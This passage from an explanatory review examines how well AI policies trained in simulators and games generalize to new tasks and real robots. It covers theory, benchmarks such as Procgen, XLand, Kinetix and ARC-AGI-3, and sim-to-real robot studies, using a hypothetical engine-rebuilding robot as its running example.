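Fickinger and colleagues' main result is about fitting the range of simulator settings to recordings from the real system, instead of guessing a wide range. They prove that with enough data the fitted range narrows to the true settings, provided that the simulator can represent reality and the recordings contain the relevant evidence. For example, if nobody in the recordings touches an injector, no amount of data will reveal the stiffness of its spring. If no setting matches reality, the method converges on the settings that fit the recordings best, which may still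 be wrong. Under Kirk and colleagues' definition, a test on a real diesel would no longer be zero-shot if engineers had fitted the simulator to recordings of that same engine.

A policy can also perform well on average and still be unsafe. *SPiDR* (2025), a paper on safe transfer, constructs a case in which every simulator is arbitrarily close to reality and domain randomization still produces an unsafe policy. The policy always picks the action with the higher reward, and in the real world that action exceeds the safety limit. Similarly, a robot could learn to tighten bolts almost to breaking point, and then snap one because the simulator slightly overstated the strength of the steel.

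Most robots fall outside these proofs for a more basic reason. Their motors can apply any force within a range, so they have infinitely many possible actions. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026), which trains a controller to balance a pole on a moving cart, notes that all the bounds its authors know of require a finite set of actions.

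A larger problem is that Chen and colleagues' theorem covers the diesel only if one of the training simulators is a diesel or close to one, and then the diesel is hardly an unseen task. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the hope behind this approach as making the training set so large that it includes the test. Success of that kind is robustness, which doesn't require any skill beyond the training contexts.

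### Training tasks that cover the new one

A theorem about new tasks has to describe what tasks share. Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, assume that every task uses the same features, which a system computes from its raw inputs, and that each task combines them in its own way. The system learns the features from *t* training tasks with *n* examples each, then learns how to combine them for a new task from *m* fresh examples. Leaving out constants and logarithms, its extra error on the new task is at most

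(1/ν) × √((C_shared + *t* × C_task) / (*n* × *t*)) + √(C_task / *m*)

C_shared measures the complexity of the features, and C_task measures the complexity of how a single task combines them. The number ν measures how diverse the training tasks are, meaning how well they cover the features a new task might need.

If ν is reasonably large, earlier training can substantially reduce the number of examples a new task requires. Suppose a robot has 1,000 sensor readings, but only three features matter and each task is a weighted sum of them. In a simple version of the theory, a system that knows the features needs about 3/1,000 as many examples of the new task as one that starts from nothing.

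When ν is zero, the bound is infinite. Suppose a system must predict the quality of a rebuilt engine from three features: how evenly the mechanic tightened the bolts, how clean the sealing surface is and how accurately the injection is timed. Each feature runs from 0 to 1, and each job weights the three differently.

| Job | Bolts | Surface | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrol job 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
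| Petrol job 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Petrol jobs 3 to 10 | various | various | 0 |
| Diesel | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Suppose the system learns the first two features correctly but mistakes oil temperature for timing. It multiplies this false feature by zero on all ten petrol jobs, so its predictions for them are perfect. Then it scores two diesels with perfect bolts, clean surfaces and the same oil temperature. The one with perfect timing should score 4 and the one with the worst possible timing should score 2, but the system gives both the same score. Neither a million more examples of the petrol jobs nor a hundred more jobs that ignore timing would reveal the mistake.

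One training job that depends on timing would make ν positive, but a slight dependence would help little. In this linear case, ν is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix AᵀA/*t*, where each row of A holds one job's weights. If nine jobs give timing a weight of 0 and one gives it 0.1, ν is at most 0.1²/10, or 0.001, and the term for the features grows at least a thousandfold. The jobs must also weight the features in different proportions. If all ten gave equal weight to bolts and surface, the system might learn only their sum.

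This resembles Thorndike and Woodworth's idea that practice carries over through identical elements, but the theorem has the advantage of defining those elements before the test. Somebody still has to find out which features a real engine job uses. The theory also shows why extra practice on the same training tasks can help on a new one. An earlier bound by Maurer and colleagues (2016) improved only with the number of training tasks, however many examples each one had. Tripuraneni and colleagues' bound also improves with the number of examples per task, as long as the tasks are diverse.

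However, their theorem does not cover a zero-shot test, because without fresh examples from the diesel, *m* is zero and the bound is infinite. A zero-shot system would need to get the diesel's weights from somewhere else, such as a work order it can interpret. The theorem also concerns prediction, not a sequence of actions, and it assumes that inputs have the same distribution in every task. A new engine breaks that assumption, and so does the move from simulated to real cameras.

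### Why no theorem covers every new task

Suppose an unfamiliar engine requires ten decisions, each with two options and one right answer, and training gave no information about any of them. If every pattern of right answers is equally likely, every policy gets five right on average and has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten. Neither more training on other engines nor a better algorithm can improve those odds, because nothing in the training is relevant to the answers.

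Kirk and colleagues make the same point about their definition of contexts, which places no limit on how much a test context may differ from the training contexts. They compare it to David Wolpert and William Macready's 1997 "no free lunch" theorem, according to which all search algorithms perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem. Improving a policy on some kinds of new context could likewise make it worse on others. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) also concludes that generalizing from only a few training contexts is impossible without enough structure and prior information.

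The engine robot could still succeed, because real engines have regularities. Manufacturers use standard threads, the same physics applies to metal in every workshop, and designers copy one another. A policy can exploit these regularities if its training or design favours them. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* suggests building the general form of the dynamics into the system. For example, engineers might know the equation that links torque to bolt tension without having simulated the diesel's bolts.

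The argument does rule out a general skill that works on every conceivable task. If the robot rebuilds the diesel, either its training and built-in assumptions suited diesels or it was lucky. Anyone who claims that the same skill extends to gearboxes needs a reason to think that gearboxes share the relevant regularities. For a policy trained from scratch, engineers can look for that reason in the simulator and the design of the system. A pretrained base model also has assumptions learned from text and video that nobody wrote down, so it is much harder to predict which machines they fit.

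## Agents trained in games and software simulators

Engineers who train an agent in a video game can list every level it has played, so they can check whether a test level is new. They can also generate thousands of levels and measure how success on new tasks depends on the number of training tasks. Doing the same with real engines would require a very large number of them. Most of these experiments both train and test in software, so they measure only the task gap.

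### New levels of the same game

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov et al., 2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple game for measuring generalization. A character starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin at the far right without touching an obstacle. A program generates each level from a number, so the supply of levels is practically endless. The researchers trained some agents on fixed sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and others on an unlimited supply. Every agent trained for 256 million time steps and then played levels it had never seen. The table shows the percentage of these levels completed by agents with two kinds of neural network.

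| Levels in training | Shallow network, training levels | Shallow network, new levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 67% | 99% | 67% |
| 500 | 98% | 71% | 99% | 80% |
| 4,000 | 90% | 78% | 98% | 96% |
| 16,000 | 89% | 88% | 98% | 98% |
| Unlimited | 91% | 90% | 98% | 98% |

An agent trained on 100 levels completes nearly all of them but fails a third of new ones, so a high training score does not show that an agent can handle new levels. With 500 training levels, the two networks differ by about one point in training and ten points on new levels. The shallow network's training score falls as the number of levels grows, presumably because it can memorise a hundred levels but not several thousand.

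The number of levels an agent needs depends on the game. In a second game, where the agent had to navigate random mazes, 16,000 training levels still left a gap of about 12 points, and the gap nearly closed only at 64,000. So there is no standard number of simulated engines that would be enough for the engine robot. If its simulator holds thirty designs, the robot could score perfectly on all thirty and still do very poorly on the next one.

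In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) extended the experiment to the 16 games of the Procgen suite and found that agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap. They also trained agents on levels in a fixed order, as in many classic video games. In most of the games, these agents became competent at the first several levels and appeared to be making progress, but tests on randomly chosen levels showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

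Even a perfect result on Procgen would be modest evidence of general skill, because each agent is tested on the game it trained on. The goal and controls stay the same, and only the layout changes. On the ladder of novelty, this is like moving to another copy of the same engine, or at most to another model of the same type.

### New goals and new machines

In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues at DeepMind (2021) varied the goals as well as the layouts. They built XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world with ramps, coloured objects and up to three players. A program writes each goal by combining simple conditions, such as being near an object, holding it or seeing another player. One goal might be to either hold a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one or keep an opponent in view. The agent sees its goal and a first-person picture,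 and earns a point for each time step the goal is met. Each game lasts 900 steps, or two minutes.

Drawing training tasks at random worked badly because many were too hard for a new agent to learn from. The team therefore adjusted the tasks to each agent's current ability. They also trained five generations of agents, with each new generation starting by imitating the best agent from the previous one. In one comparison, performance was about 65% lower when tasks were not adjusted to the agent's ability.

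The final agent scored points on 95% of the held-out tasks, and the researchers judged the remaining tasks impossible even for a person. However, the agent scored points if it met its goal for at least one time step, about an eighth of a second, even if it failed immediately afterward. The 95% figure therefore doesn't establish near-perfect generalization.

The hand-designed tasks are more informative, because the training generator could not have produced some of them, such as one in which the agent had to reach an object on an upper floor with no ramp leading to it. The agent threw objects about until a slab landed against the upper floor, used a gadget to freeze the slab in place, and walked up it. Stooke and colleagues allow that this may have come from a habit of moving objects around when the agent doesn't know what to do, rather than from inventing a tool.

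The agent's failures make the more modest explanation more plausible. It failed when it had to build several ramps to climb several floors, although an agent that understood how to make one ramp should at least sometimes manage a second. It also failed to lure another player onto a particular floor, even when that player was following it. In a third task, the agent's target was across a chasm, and the agent walked into the chasm and stayed there, having never encountered a place in training that it could not escape. Similarly, a robot trained on simulated engines that reset after every mistake might not avoid doing irreversible damage to a real cylinder head.

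Thirty minutes of further training on a hand-made task improved the results. Stooke and colleagues report average scores of at least 9% of the theoretical maximum (900 points per task) for agents trained from scratch for thirty minutes, 39% for the general agent on its first attempt, and 77% for the general agent after thirty minutes' practice. The general agent also learned to lead the other player. Hammerton drew the same distinction for human trainees between a good first attempt and savings in later learning. Here the savings were large even where the first attempt failed completely.

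TechTalks' *Is DeepMind's new reinforcement learning system a step toward general AI?* quotes the computer scientist Sathyanaraya Raghavachary, who argued that agents which understood the high-level structure of their tasks would not have needed 200 billion steps of training. At XLand's normal speed, that is about 850 years of play. But a slow learner can reach the same understanding as a quick one. The 850 years matter more as a reason to suspect that the agent had already met something close to each test task, and it failed at the chasm, which it certainly had not met.

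XLand changes the agent's goal, but the agent's body works the same way throughout. Kinetix, a simulator from the University of Oxford, instead keeps the goal fixed and changes the machine the agent controls. The agent must always make a green shape touch a blue one while keeping it away from red ones. Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (*Kinetix*, 2024) generated tens of millions of two-dimensional machines out of circles, polygons, joints, motors and thrusters. A machine may be a car, an arm or an arrangement of parts that nobody would have designed.

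Most random machines make useless lessons, because the task is either trivial or impossible. The researchers estimated an agent's chance of success *p* on each level and preferred levels with a high value of

learnability = *p* × (1 − *p*)

A level the agent solves half the time gets the maximum score of 0.25. A level it solves 1% of the time scores about 0.01, and a level it always or never solves scores zero. At the largest level size, agents whose training levels were not selected by this score did worse on the test levels than a random policy.

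The 74 handmade test levels included a lunar lander, a pinball table and several walking machines. An agent trained on small machines for 5 billion steps solved most of the small test levels without having seen them before. An agent trained on medium-sized machines solved some of the medium-sized levels. On the large levels, success rose slowly and unevenly.

Earlier practice helped the general agent learn one hard level that it rarely solved at first. A car has to jump a gap, and to gain enough speed it must first back away from the goal. Training gives the agent a small reward for getting closer, so backing away reduces its reward. An agent trained on this level alone for a billion steps never reached the goal. The general agent reached it on about 5% of its first attempts, and a little further practice made it reliable. A 5% success rate would count as failure in a zero-shot test, but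 it gives trial and error something to reinforce. Matthews and colleagues warn that this was unusual and happened on only 2 of the 74 levels. The general agent failed completely at first with two of the walking machines, but learned to control them with further practice.

"Unseen" is a weaker claim for Kinetix's test levels than for XLand's hand-made tasks. Kinetix's general agent had not practised any of the 74 test levels before first attempting them, but Matthews and colleagues state that the random generator could in principle have produced every one. XLand's hand-made tasks included an upper floor without a ramp, which its generator could never have produced. When a company reports that its robot rebuilt an engine that was missing from the simulator, it should also say whether the simulator's random variations could have produced that engine.

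### Physics questions written by a simulator

Nobody can list everything a language model read in pretraining, so experiments on these models compare each trained model with its base model. *Solving Physics Olympiad via Reinforcement Learning on Physics Simulators* (Prabhudesai, Satpathy and colleagues, 2026) describes Sim2Reason, a method that trains a language model to answer exam questions about simulated scenes without acting in them. A program assembles a random scene from parts such as blocks, pulleys and springs, joined only in ways that make physical sense. The simulator computes how the scene moves and records speeds and forces. The program then describes the scene in words and asks about one recorded quantity, such as the velocity of a block after three seconds. The model writes out its reasoning and earns a reward if its final answer is within 5% of the simulator's.

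Some of these questions can be answered with a shortcut, a rule that works on the training tasks but fails when the task changes. Suppose a block slides down a wedge that can slide along the floor. For certain questions, a model that wrongly treats the two as one object still gets the right number. To catch such questions, the program removes one part of the scene at a time, or locks a joint, and runs the simulation again. If the answer stays the same, the question didn't depend on that part or joint, and the program discards the question. The filter removed only about 15% of the questions, but training raised the smallest model's olympiad score from 5.7% to 13.2% with the filter and to only 7.1% without it.

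The main test used 77 mechanics problems from the International Physics Olympiad, a competition for secondary-school students. The models are from the Qwen family, with sizes in billions of parameters.

| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 5.7% | 13.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 10.7% | 15.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 16.1% | 20.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 19.8% | 25.2% |
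| Qwen3, 30 billion | 35.6% | 40.0% |

On a set of 77 problems, a 5-point gain is about four more correct answers. One such gain could easily be luck. All five models improved, which makes luck less likely, although they all answered the same 77 problems.

It's harder to say how much of the gain came from the simulated physics. The chess studies showed why a comparison group needs equally demanding training of another kind, and Prabhudesai and colleagues provide something close to that. They trained the smallest model with reinforcement learning on 17,000 ordinary mathematics problems instead of simulated physics, and its olympiad score rose from 5.7% to 10.0%. This improvement was more than half as large as the one from training on simulated mechanics.

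The advantage over training on mathematics disappears for the 32-billion-parameter model. Two other groups trained the same base model on mathematics, and their versions scored 24.7% and 25.5% on the olympiad problems, compared with 25.2% after training on simulated mechanics. The amounts of training weren't matched, so this doesn't prove that the physics was useless. But practice at careful calculation would explain the result about as well as new knowledge of how objects move.

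Prabhudesai and colleagues give one example to the contrary. Their simulator cannot represent a problem about a rocket leaving a planet near a star without special additions. The 32-billion-parameter base model failed the problem in all eight attempts, while the trained model solved it in four. One would expect this result if the model had learned something broader than the simulated scenes, such as keeping track of forces and energy. But this is a single problem, and better algebra could also have helped.

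The announcement from the CMU Robotics Institute describes the method as letting AI learn "through observation and interaction" in virtual worlds, much as scientists do. In the experiments, however, the models were given a written description and produced a written answer, without watching a block slide or choosing where to push it. The correct answers came from the simulator, so the experiments measured transfer from machine-written exam questions to human-written ones. This is a real change of task, but a much smaller one than going from practising on a simulated engine to working on a physical one.

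### From games to mathematics

Some researchers have removed physics and mathematics from the training. In *Play to Generalize*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) used two small games to train a 7-billion-parameter model that accepts images and text. One was Snake, in which the player steers a growing snake towards apples while avoiding collisions. In the other, the model received two pictures of an object and had to identify whether it had been rotated by 90 or 180 degrees. The researchers then gave the model tests that included neither game.

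| Test | Base model | After both games |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with pictures | 47.7% | 50.6% |
| Geometry | 44.8% | 57.1% |
| Arithmetic about scenes of blocks | 54.9% | 81.7% |
| University-level questions in six fields | 45.7% | 47.7% |

Scores on geometry questions and on arithmetic questions about blocks improved a lot, while scores on general mathematics and the university questions improved by 2 or 3 points. Snake, which is played on a grid, helped more with questions about coordinates, and the rotation game helped more with questions about angles and lengths. Thorndike and Woodworth, who argued that transfer depends on elements the tasks share, would have predicted something similar.

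A control experiment rewarded the model for matching random moves in Snake instead of good ones. Its average score across mathematics, geometry and the block questions was 49.4%, practically the same as the base model's 49.1%, whereas rewarding good moves gave 62.3%. To improve, the model had to learn something about playing well, not just practise producing answers in the required format.

However, the instructions for Snake included advice written by another language model, such as to find the nearest apple by calculating distances on the grid. Without this advice, training on Snake raised the mathematics score by 0.3 points instead of 1.7, and the geometry score by about 5 points instead of 10. Some of the transfer may therefore have come from practising mathematics that the advice had added to the game.

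*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained models on three text-based games: noughts and crosses, a very simple form of poker, and a negotiation over resources. Each model played against itself, so its opponent improved as it did. A 4-billion-parameter model's average score on eight tests of mathematics and general reasoning rose from 34.0% to 44.5%, and training on poker alone raised it to 43.4%. Liu and colleagues point to habits that the games and the tests share. A poker player deciding whether to match a bet has to multiply each possible gain or loss by its probability, and the same calculation solves many exam questions. Players also have to work through the opponent's possible hands case by case, as in a mathematical proof.

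Another explanation is that the base model could already do much of the mathematics and the games made it reason longer before answering. There is some support for this in the results from different starting models. The 4-billion-parameter model, which had not previously been trained to follow instructions, gained 10.5 points, while a Llama model that had been gained only 2.0. Xie and colleagues and Prabhudesai and colleagues also found that their models' answers grew longer as their scores rose. Researchers could separate the explanations by making the base model write equally long answers and measuring how much of the gap remained.

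### Imitation and trial and error

The training method can matter as much as the training tasks. The studies of Sim2Reason, Snake and self-play each compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate worked examples. Both methods used the same kind of task, so the tasks alone cannot explain the differences in results.

| Study and test | Base model | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
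|---|---|---|---|
| Prabhudesai and colleagues, olympiad mechanics | 19.8% | 15.9% | 25.2% |
| Xie and colleagues, mathematics, geometry and block questions | 49.1% | 47.2% | 62.3% |
| Liu and colleagues, eight reasoning tests | 34.0% | 39.7% | 44.5% |

Reinforcement learning did better than imitation every time. Prabhudesai and colleagues suggest that imitation moves a model further from its starting point and so makes it forget things it could already do. Reinforcement learning strengthens solutions that the model already produces, which usually changes it less. In Xie and colleagues' study, imitating good play in Snake lowered the model's geometry score from 44.8% to 32.1%.

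Imitation did help in the study of self-play, possibly because the model had no earlier training in answering questions, so it had less to forget and more to gain from seeing any worked reasoning. But the same game can raise or lower a model's geometry score depending on how the model learns it, which weakens the general claim that practice in a simulator builds general skill.

### Training that resembles the test

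Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in 2025 that developers choose training environments that resemble the tests used to judge their models. A high score would then be weak evidence of ability on anything else. For instance, a company that expects inspectors to bring a V6 diesel can leave that engine out of its simulator and still prepare for the test by filling the simulator with other V engines and other diesels.

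Sim2Reason fits this argument in part. Its simulator covers mostly mechanics, and Prabhudesai and colleagues restricted their physics tests to mechanics. The 32-billion-parameter model gained most on questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam, where its score rose from 34.4% to 52.3%. The researchers note that many of those questions closely match what the simulator covers. On two other sets of physics problems, the model gained 3 to 4 points. Testing mechanics after training on mechanics is sensible, but it can't show whether the training would help with problems about heat or light.

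The experiments with Snake and poker are the natural reply to Sutskever, because neither game resembles a geometry exam. But the tests could still have influenced the training. Xie and colleagues compared several versions of Snake, with different instructions, rewards and levels of difficulty, by scoring the trained models on the same kinds of question that appear in their main results. In each comparison, they adopted the version with the best average score. Choosing versions this way can make a game good preparation for a test it doesn't resemble.

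Training for the test is arguably fine when the test matches the job. A workshop that services only V6 diesels has good reason to want a robot trained on similar engines. The robot's success is evidence that it was well prepared for those engines, but the workshop should not expect it to work on a gearbox too.

### Games that nobody has practised

A better test would use tasks that developers cannot see while they choose the training. Unfamiliar video games suit this well because they are easy to invent and a player has to work out the rules by playing. NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can’t Beat a New Video Game* summarises a paper in which Julian Togelius and colleagues argue that AI still fails at such games. According to them, systems trained by reinforcement learning become experts in the exact games they practised, but can fail when colours or positions on the screen change. Planning programs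 like those for chess need a fast and accurate simulation of the game, which most video games don't offer. Language models do surprisingly badly at unfamiliar games, and their successes at well-known ones often depend on extra software written for that game.

Much of the earlier evidence fits this account. Xie and colleagues also tested the models they had trained on Snake and rotation on seven Atari games the models had not practised. Their total score nearly doubled, from 1,253 to 2,251, but two of the games account for about 90% of the increase. The Pong score didn't change, and the Breakout score fell from 9 to 0. Total points are also a poor measure across different games, because games that award hundreds of points at a time dominate the sum.

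The claim about language models is now out of date, at least for small games. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, runs ARC-AGI-3, a collection of unfamiliar interactive games that people can solve without special training. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the test in March, reported a best score of about 0.5% among leading models. In July, the foundation measured 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which the foundation published in September, reported 62.7% for that model.

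The September report also gives a second score, 99.9%, for the same model on the same day. The two scores come from different harnesses, the software that passes the game to the model and manages what it can remember of its earlier moves. The lower score comes from a standard harness that is the same for all companies' models, and the foundation uses it for comparisons. The higher score comes from a harness with memory-management features that OpenAI designed. The 37-point gap is larger than most of the training effects described above, so a score on a new game measures the model and its harness together. The same problem would arise with a robot that could rebuild a diesel engine only with software that tracked which bolts it had already removed.

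Togelius and colleagues were right that surrounding software can account for a large part of a success. But they objected to software written for one particular game, and better memory management could help with almost any long task. Even with the standard harness, a score of 62.7% is hard to reconcile with a general inability to play new games.

Their own standard, as NYU Tandon describes it, is stricter than ARC-AGI-3. A general player would learn a new video game from scratch in about the time a skilled person needs, perhaps tens of hours, with no earlier exposure and no massive simulation. ARC-AGI-3's games are much smaller than such video games. They are new to GPT-6 Astra, but outsiders cannot tell how many similar puzzles it had practised, because nobody outside OpenAI knows everything it trained on.

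### What a game leaves out

The agents in these experiments get information that a robot would have to find out for itself. Kinetix gives its agents the exact position, speed, mass and friction of every part. A mechanic has to turn an old bolt to learn how much friction there is in its thread, and may shear the bolt by doing so. Matthews and colleagues state that transfer to real robots is not a goal of their two-dimensional simulator.

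Games are also more predictable than workshops. In Procgen and Kinetix, the same action in the same situation always has the same result, while two apparently identical gaskets can seal differently. A game program can check at every moment whether the player has succeeded, but a robot's badly fitted piston ring may go undetected until the engine runs, hours later. The XLand agent may have walked into the chasm because an agent that ruins a level gets another one.

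The tests of language models also don't measure the physical skills needed to carry out a plan. A model that has become better at mechanics problems might work out why a cylinder head needs even pressure and choose a good order for tightening the bolts. A robot would still have to find each bolt with a camera, seat the socket squarely and notice when a thread begins to bind. In the table of four conditions for the engine robot, software experiments can provide the figure for a new engine in simulation, at lower cost and with better controls than any workshop, but the figure for the same engine in the workshop has to come from experiments with real machines.

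## Robot policies trained in simulation and run on real machines

A policy trained in simulation can fail on a real robot even when the task stays the same. Engineers have to solve this problem before a policy can do an unfamiliar real-world task, such as rebuilding an engine it wasn't trained on. The usual remedy is domain randomization, in which they choose which parts of the simulator's appearance and physics to vary during training and by how much, then count how often the policy succeeds on a real robot.

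### How to randomize a simulator

For the engine robot, the procedure would go like this.

1. Engineers list the features of the workshop that the simulator may get wrong, such as the colour of the metal, the angle of the camera, the friction in a thread and the delay between a command and a movement.
2. They give each feature a range. Friction might run from half to twice their best estimate.
3. At the start of each attempt, a program draws a value for every feature and builds that version of the workshop.
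4. The policy practises in a great many versions, with no information about the values in any of them.
5. Engineers load the policy into the real robot without measuring the real friction or matching the real lighting.

Varying appearance and varying physics help for different reasons. If every simulated bolt is dark grey, the policy may learn to find bolts by their colour, which fails on a rusty engine. Changing the colour from one attempt to the next forces the policy to rely on a bolt's shape. But a policy can't ignore friction and still turn the bolt correctly. When friction varies, the policy must either move in a way that suits the whole range of friction or find out how much there is by trying, as with the left-handed threads.

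A very wide range weakens the mathematical guarantee and can make the task too hard to learn. The method also protects only against errors that someone thought to list.

An early demonstration dealt only with visual appearance. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks from Simulation to the Real World* (2017), Josh Tobin and colleagues trained a neural network to locate simple objects in simulated images with random, deliberately unrealistic textures. On real camera images, its estimates were accurate to about 1.5 centimetres. A robot using these estimates grasped the right object in 38 of 40 attempts, but an ordinary planning program worked out its movements.

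OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) applied the method to a much harder physical skill. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a policy to turn the faces of a cube with a single five-fingered hand. They also automated the choice of ranges. Training began in one version of the simulator, and a program widened a range whenever the policy did well at its edge. In ten trials on the real hand, the best policy succeeded 60% of the time on an easier scramble and 20% of the time on the hardest kind. It kept working when the researchers put a rubber glove on the hand or tied two fingers together, neither of which had happened in simulation.

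The policy was impressively robust, but its task was fixed. A conventional program decided which face to turn next, and the policy had been trained to turn the faces of the same kind of cube. OpenAI showed transfer from simulation to a real robot but did not test the policy on an unseen task.

### New objects in new rooms

The research institute Ai2 tried to cross the reality gap in a wider range of situations. Its model MolmoBot, described in *MolmoB0T* (2026), is a vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Ai2 took a model pretrained on images and text and trained it to imitate demonstrations from a collection of 1.7 million generated in simulation. A planning program, rather than a person, chose each grasp and path in these demonstrations, and it tried again after some failures so that the policy could learn to recover.

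The demonstrations covered two robots, a Franka arm on a fixed base and the RB-Y1, a two-armed mobile robot. Both robots picked objects up and put them into or next to other things, and the RB-Y1 also opened drawers, cabinets and doors. Ai2 randomized the lighting, surface textures, friction, weights and camera positions, and disturbed the planner's movements so that the demonstrations included small errors.

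The main real-world test used the Franka arm in four settings at two institutions, with 120 pick-and-place attempts per policy. MolmoBot succeeded in 79.2% of them. The best competing policy, π0.5 from the company Physical Intelligence, succeeded in 39.2%, although it had trained on more than 10,000 hours of real-world data and then on recordings from the same kind of arm.

The two models have different designs, so the training data may not explain the whole 40-point difference. Ai2 therefore trained another model with the same design as π0, the predecessor of π0.5, on simulated data alone. This model reached 46.5%, far higher than the version of π0 trained on data from real robots. The comparison is good evidence that the simulated data was more useful than the real data for these tasks.

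The test measured picking and placing, which MolmoBot had practised in simulation, though the objects and rooms were new to it. The equivalent for the engine robot would be working in new workshops on other copies of the engine it had practised on, or at most on other models of the same type. The test also suited MolmoBot better than π0.5, whose developers intended it for a much wider range of household jobs.

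MolmoBot did much worse at opening doors, which requires grasping the handle precisely and then moving the arm and base together. A version trained only on doors succeeded in 77.7% of simulated attempts. On three real doors, it grasped the handle in four of nine attempts and opened the door in two. Hardware faults disrupted the real trials, so they give only a rough idea of the reality gap for this task.

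The published pick-and-place scores don't measure the reality gap, because the simulated tests used a different and more varied set of objects than the real-world tests. MolmoBot averaged 64.1% in simulation, less than in the real world. Policies can also transfer poorly from real robots to simulation. π0.5, which had learned from real robots, averaged only 10% in the simulator, and further training on Ai2's simulated data raised this to 36%.

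The experiments in *MolmoB0T* only weakly support Ai2's claim that diversity across environments and objects matters more than repeating the same scenario at scale. With the number of demonstrations fixed at 50,000, adding more environments made little difference to how well a policy picked up objects. Adding more categories of object helped in simulation, but the real-world benefit soon levelled off. Increasing demonstrations from 10,000 to 50,000 within the same set of environments helped. The experiments covered only one simple task, with 30 real-world attempts per policy, and each environment already contained several rooms. Diversity may matter more for harder tasks.

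The policy also did about equally well on familiar and unfamiliar categories of object. Ai2 suggests that the pretrained model may already have been able to recognise the unfamiliar ones. If so, the policy learned to grasp in simulation, but its ability to handle new categories came partly from internet images.

### Copying the room instead

Engineers can also try to make one simulated room as accurate as possible. In *Zero-HLM*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) photographed a real room with a smartphone, built a simulated copy and used it to train a humanoid robot. The robot had to put a banana in a basket, move a hat from low down to the top of a cabinet, and carry a basket to a stool after closing a cabinet door with its foot.

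For each task, people steered the simulated robot through 15 successful demonstrations. A program then adapted these to other starting points and object positions, ran each new version in the simulator and kept the ones that worked. The researchers used the resulting demonstrations to fine-tune a pretrained VLA, and compared it with versions trained on demonstrations from people steering the real robot. The table shows how many of 20 real-world attempts at each task succeeded.

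| Demonstrations per job | Banana | Hat | Basket | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 real | 8 | 11 | 9 | 46.7% |
| 100 simulated | 7 | 10 | 9 | 43.3% |
| 800 simulated | 12 | 15 | 13 | 66.7% |
| 100 real and 800 simulated | 11 | 12 | 9 | 53.3% |

One hundred simulated demonstrations were about as useful as 100 real ones, since the totals differ by only two successes in 60. The advantage of simulation is that engineers can make more demonstrations. In this study, simulation produced successful ones about 1.8 times as fast as people did with the real robot, and a computer can keep producing them overnight.

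Yang and colleagues also tested one policy both in simulation and on a real robot, which few studies do. After training on 100 simulated demonstrations, the policy completed the banana task in 39 of 100 simulated attempts and 7 of 20 real ones. The apparent gap is 4 percentage points, but with so few real attempts, the true real-world success rate could plausibly be between 15% and 60%.

In another test, the researchers moved the robot's starting point, the objects or the places where the objects should go. The policy trained on 100 real demonstrations succeeded in 23% of these attempts, compared with 69% for one trained on 800 simulated demonstrations. However, the researchers had generated simulated demonstrations for the altered layouts, while the real demonstrations covered only the original one. The result shows how easily a simulator can cover more layouts, but not that the policy could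 handle a layout missing from its training, let alone a fourth job.

In *Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer of World-Action Models from Synthetic Priors*, Wang, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) returned to randomization with a different kind of model, a world-action model, which predicts future camera images together with the robot's actions. They started with a model pretrained on video and trained it on about 800 simulated demonstrations for each of four tasks, varying textures, lights, camera positions and object placement. On a real arm, it lifted a banana in five of ten attempts and a brick in five of ten. It opened a drawer in two of ten attempts and put a strawberry in a bowl twice.

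The average of 35% was higher than the 25% that a simpler policy achieved after 50 real demonstrations per task. Wang and colleagues caution that this isn't a fair comparison of the two designs, because the training data differed too. They also report that the robot lifted a bottle it hadn't seen in training, which they take as a sign of reusable skills. They don't give a success rate for the bottle, and the robot had already practised lifting other objects.

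### When a new task is a case of the old one

A policy can cope with a new task if its training task was general enough to include it. Kedia, Lum and colleagues (2026) used this idea in *SimToolReal* to teach a robot hand to use tools. They trained the policy to move an object through a series of required poses, each a position and an orientation, and never trained it on hammering or sweeping.

A program generated crude practice objects by joining a handle to a head, each a cylinder or a box of random size. It gave the two parts different densities because the head of a real hammer is much denser than its handle. In each attempt, the simulated hand had to pick up one of these objects from a table and move it to a random pose. Each later pose was close to the one before it, so a series of them resembled a continuous movement.

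After the hand had grasped the object, most of the reward came from a simple formula. Let *d* be the object's present distance from the required pose, and let *d*\* be the smallest distance the hand has achieved so far for that pose. Then

reward = max(*d*\* − *d*, 0) + a bonus if *d* is below a set tolerance

To make *d* reflect orientation as well as position, the researchers marked four points on the object and set *d* to the distance of the point furthest from its target. If the smallest distance so far is 10 centimetres and the hand reduces it to 8, the hand receives a reward for the 2 centimetres of progress. If the distance then rises to 9 and returns to 8, the hand receives nothing more, so it can't build up reward by moving the object back and forth.

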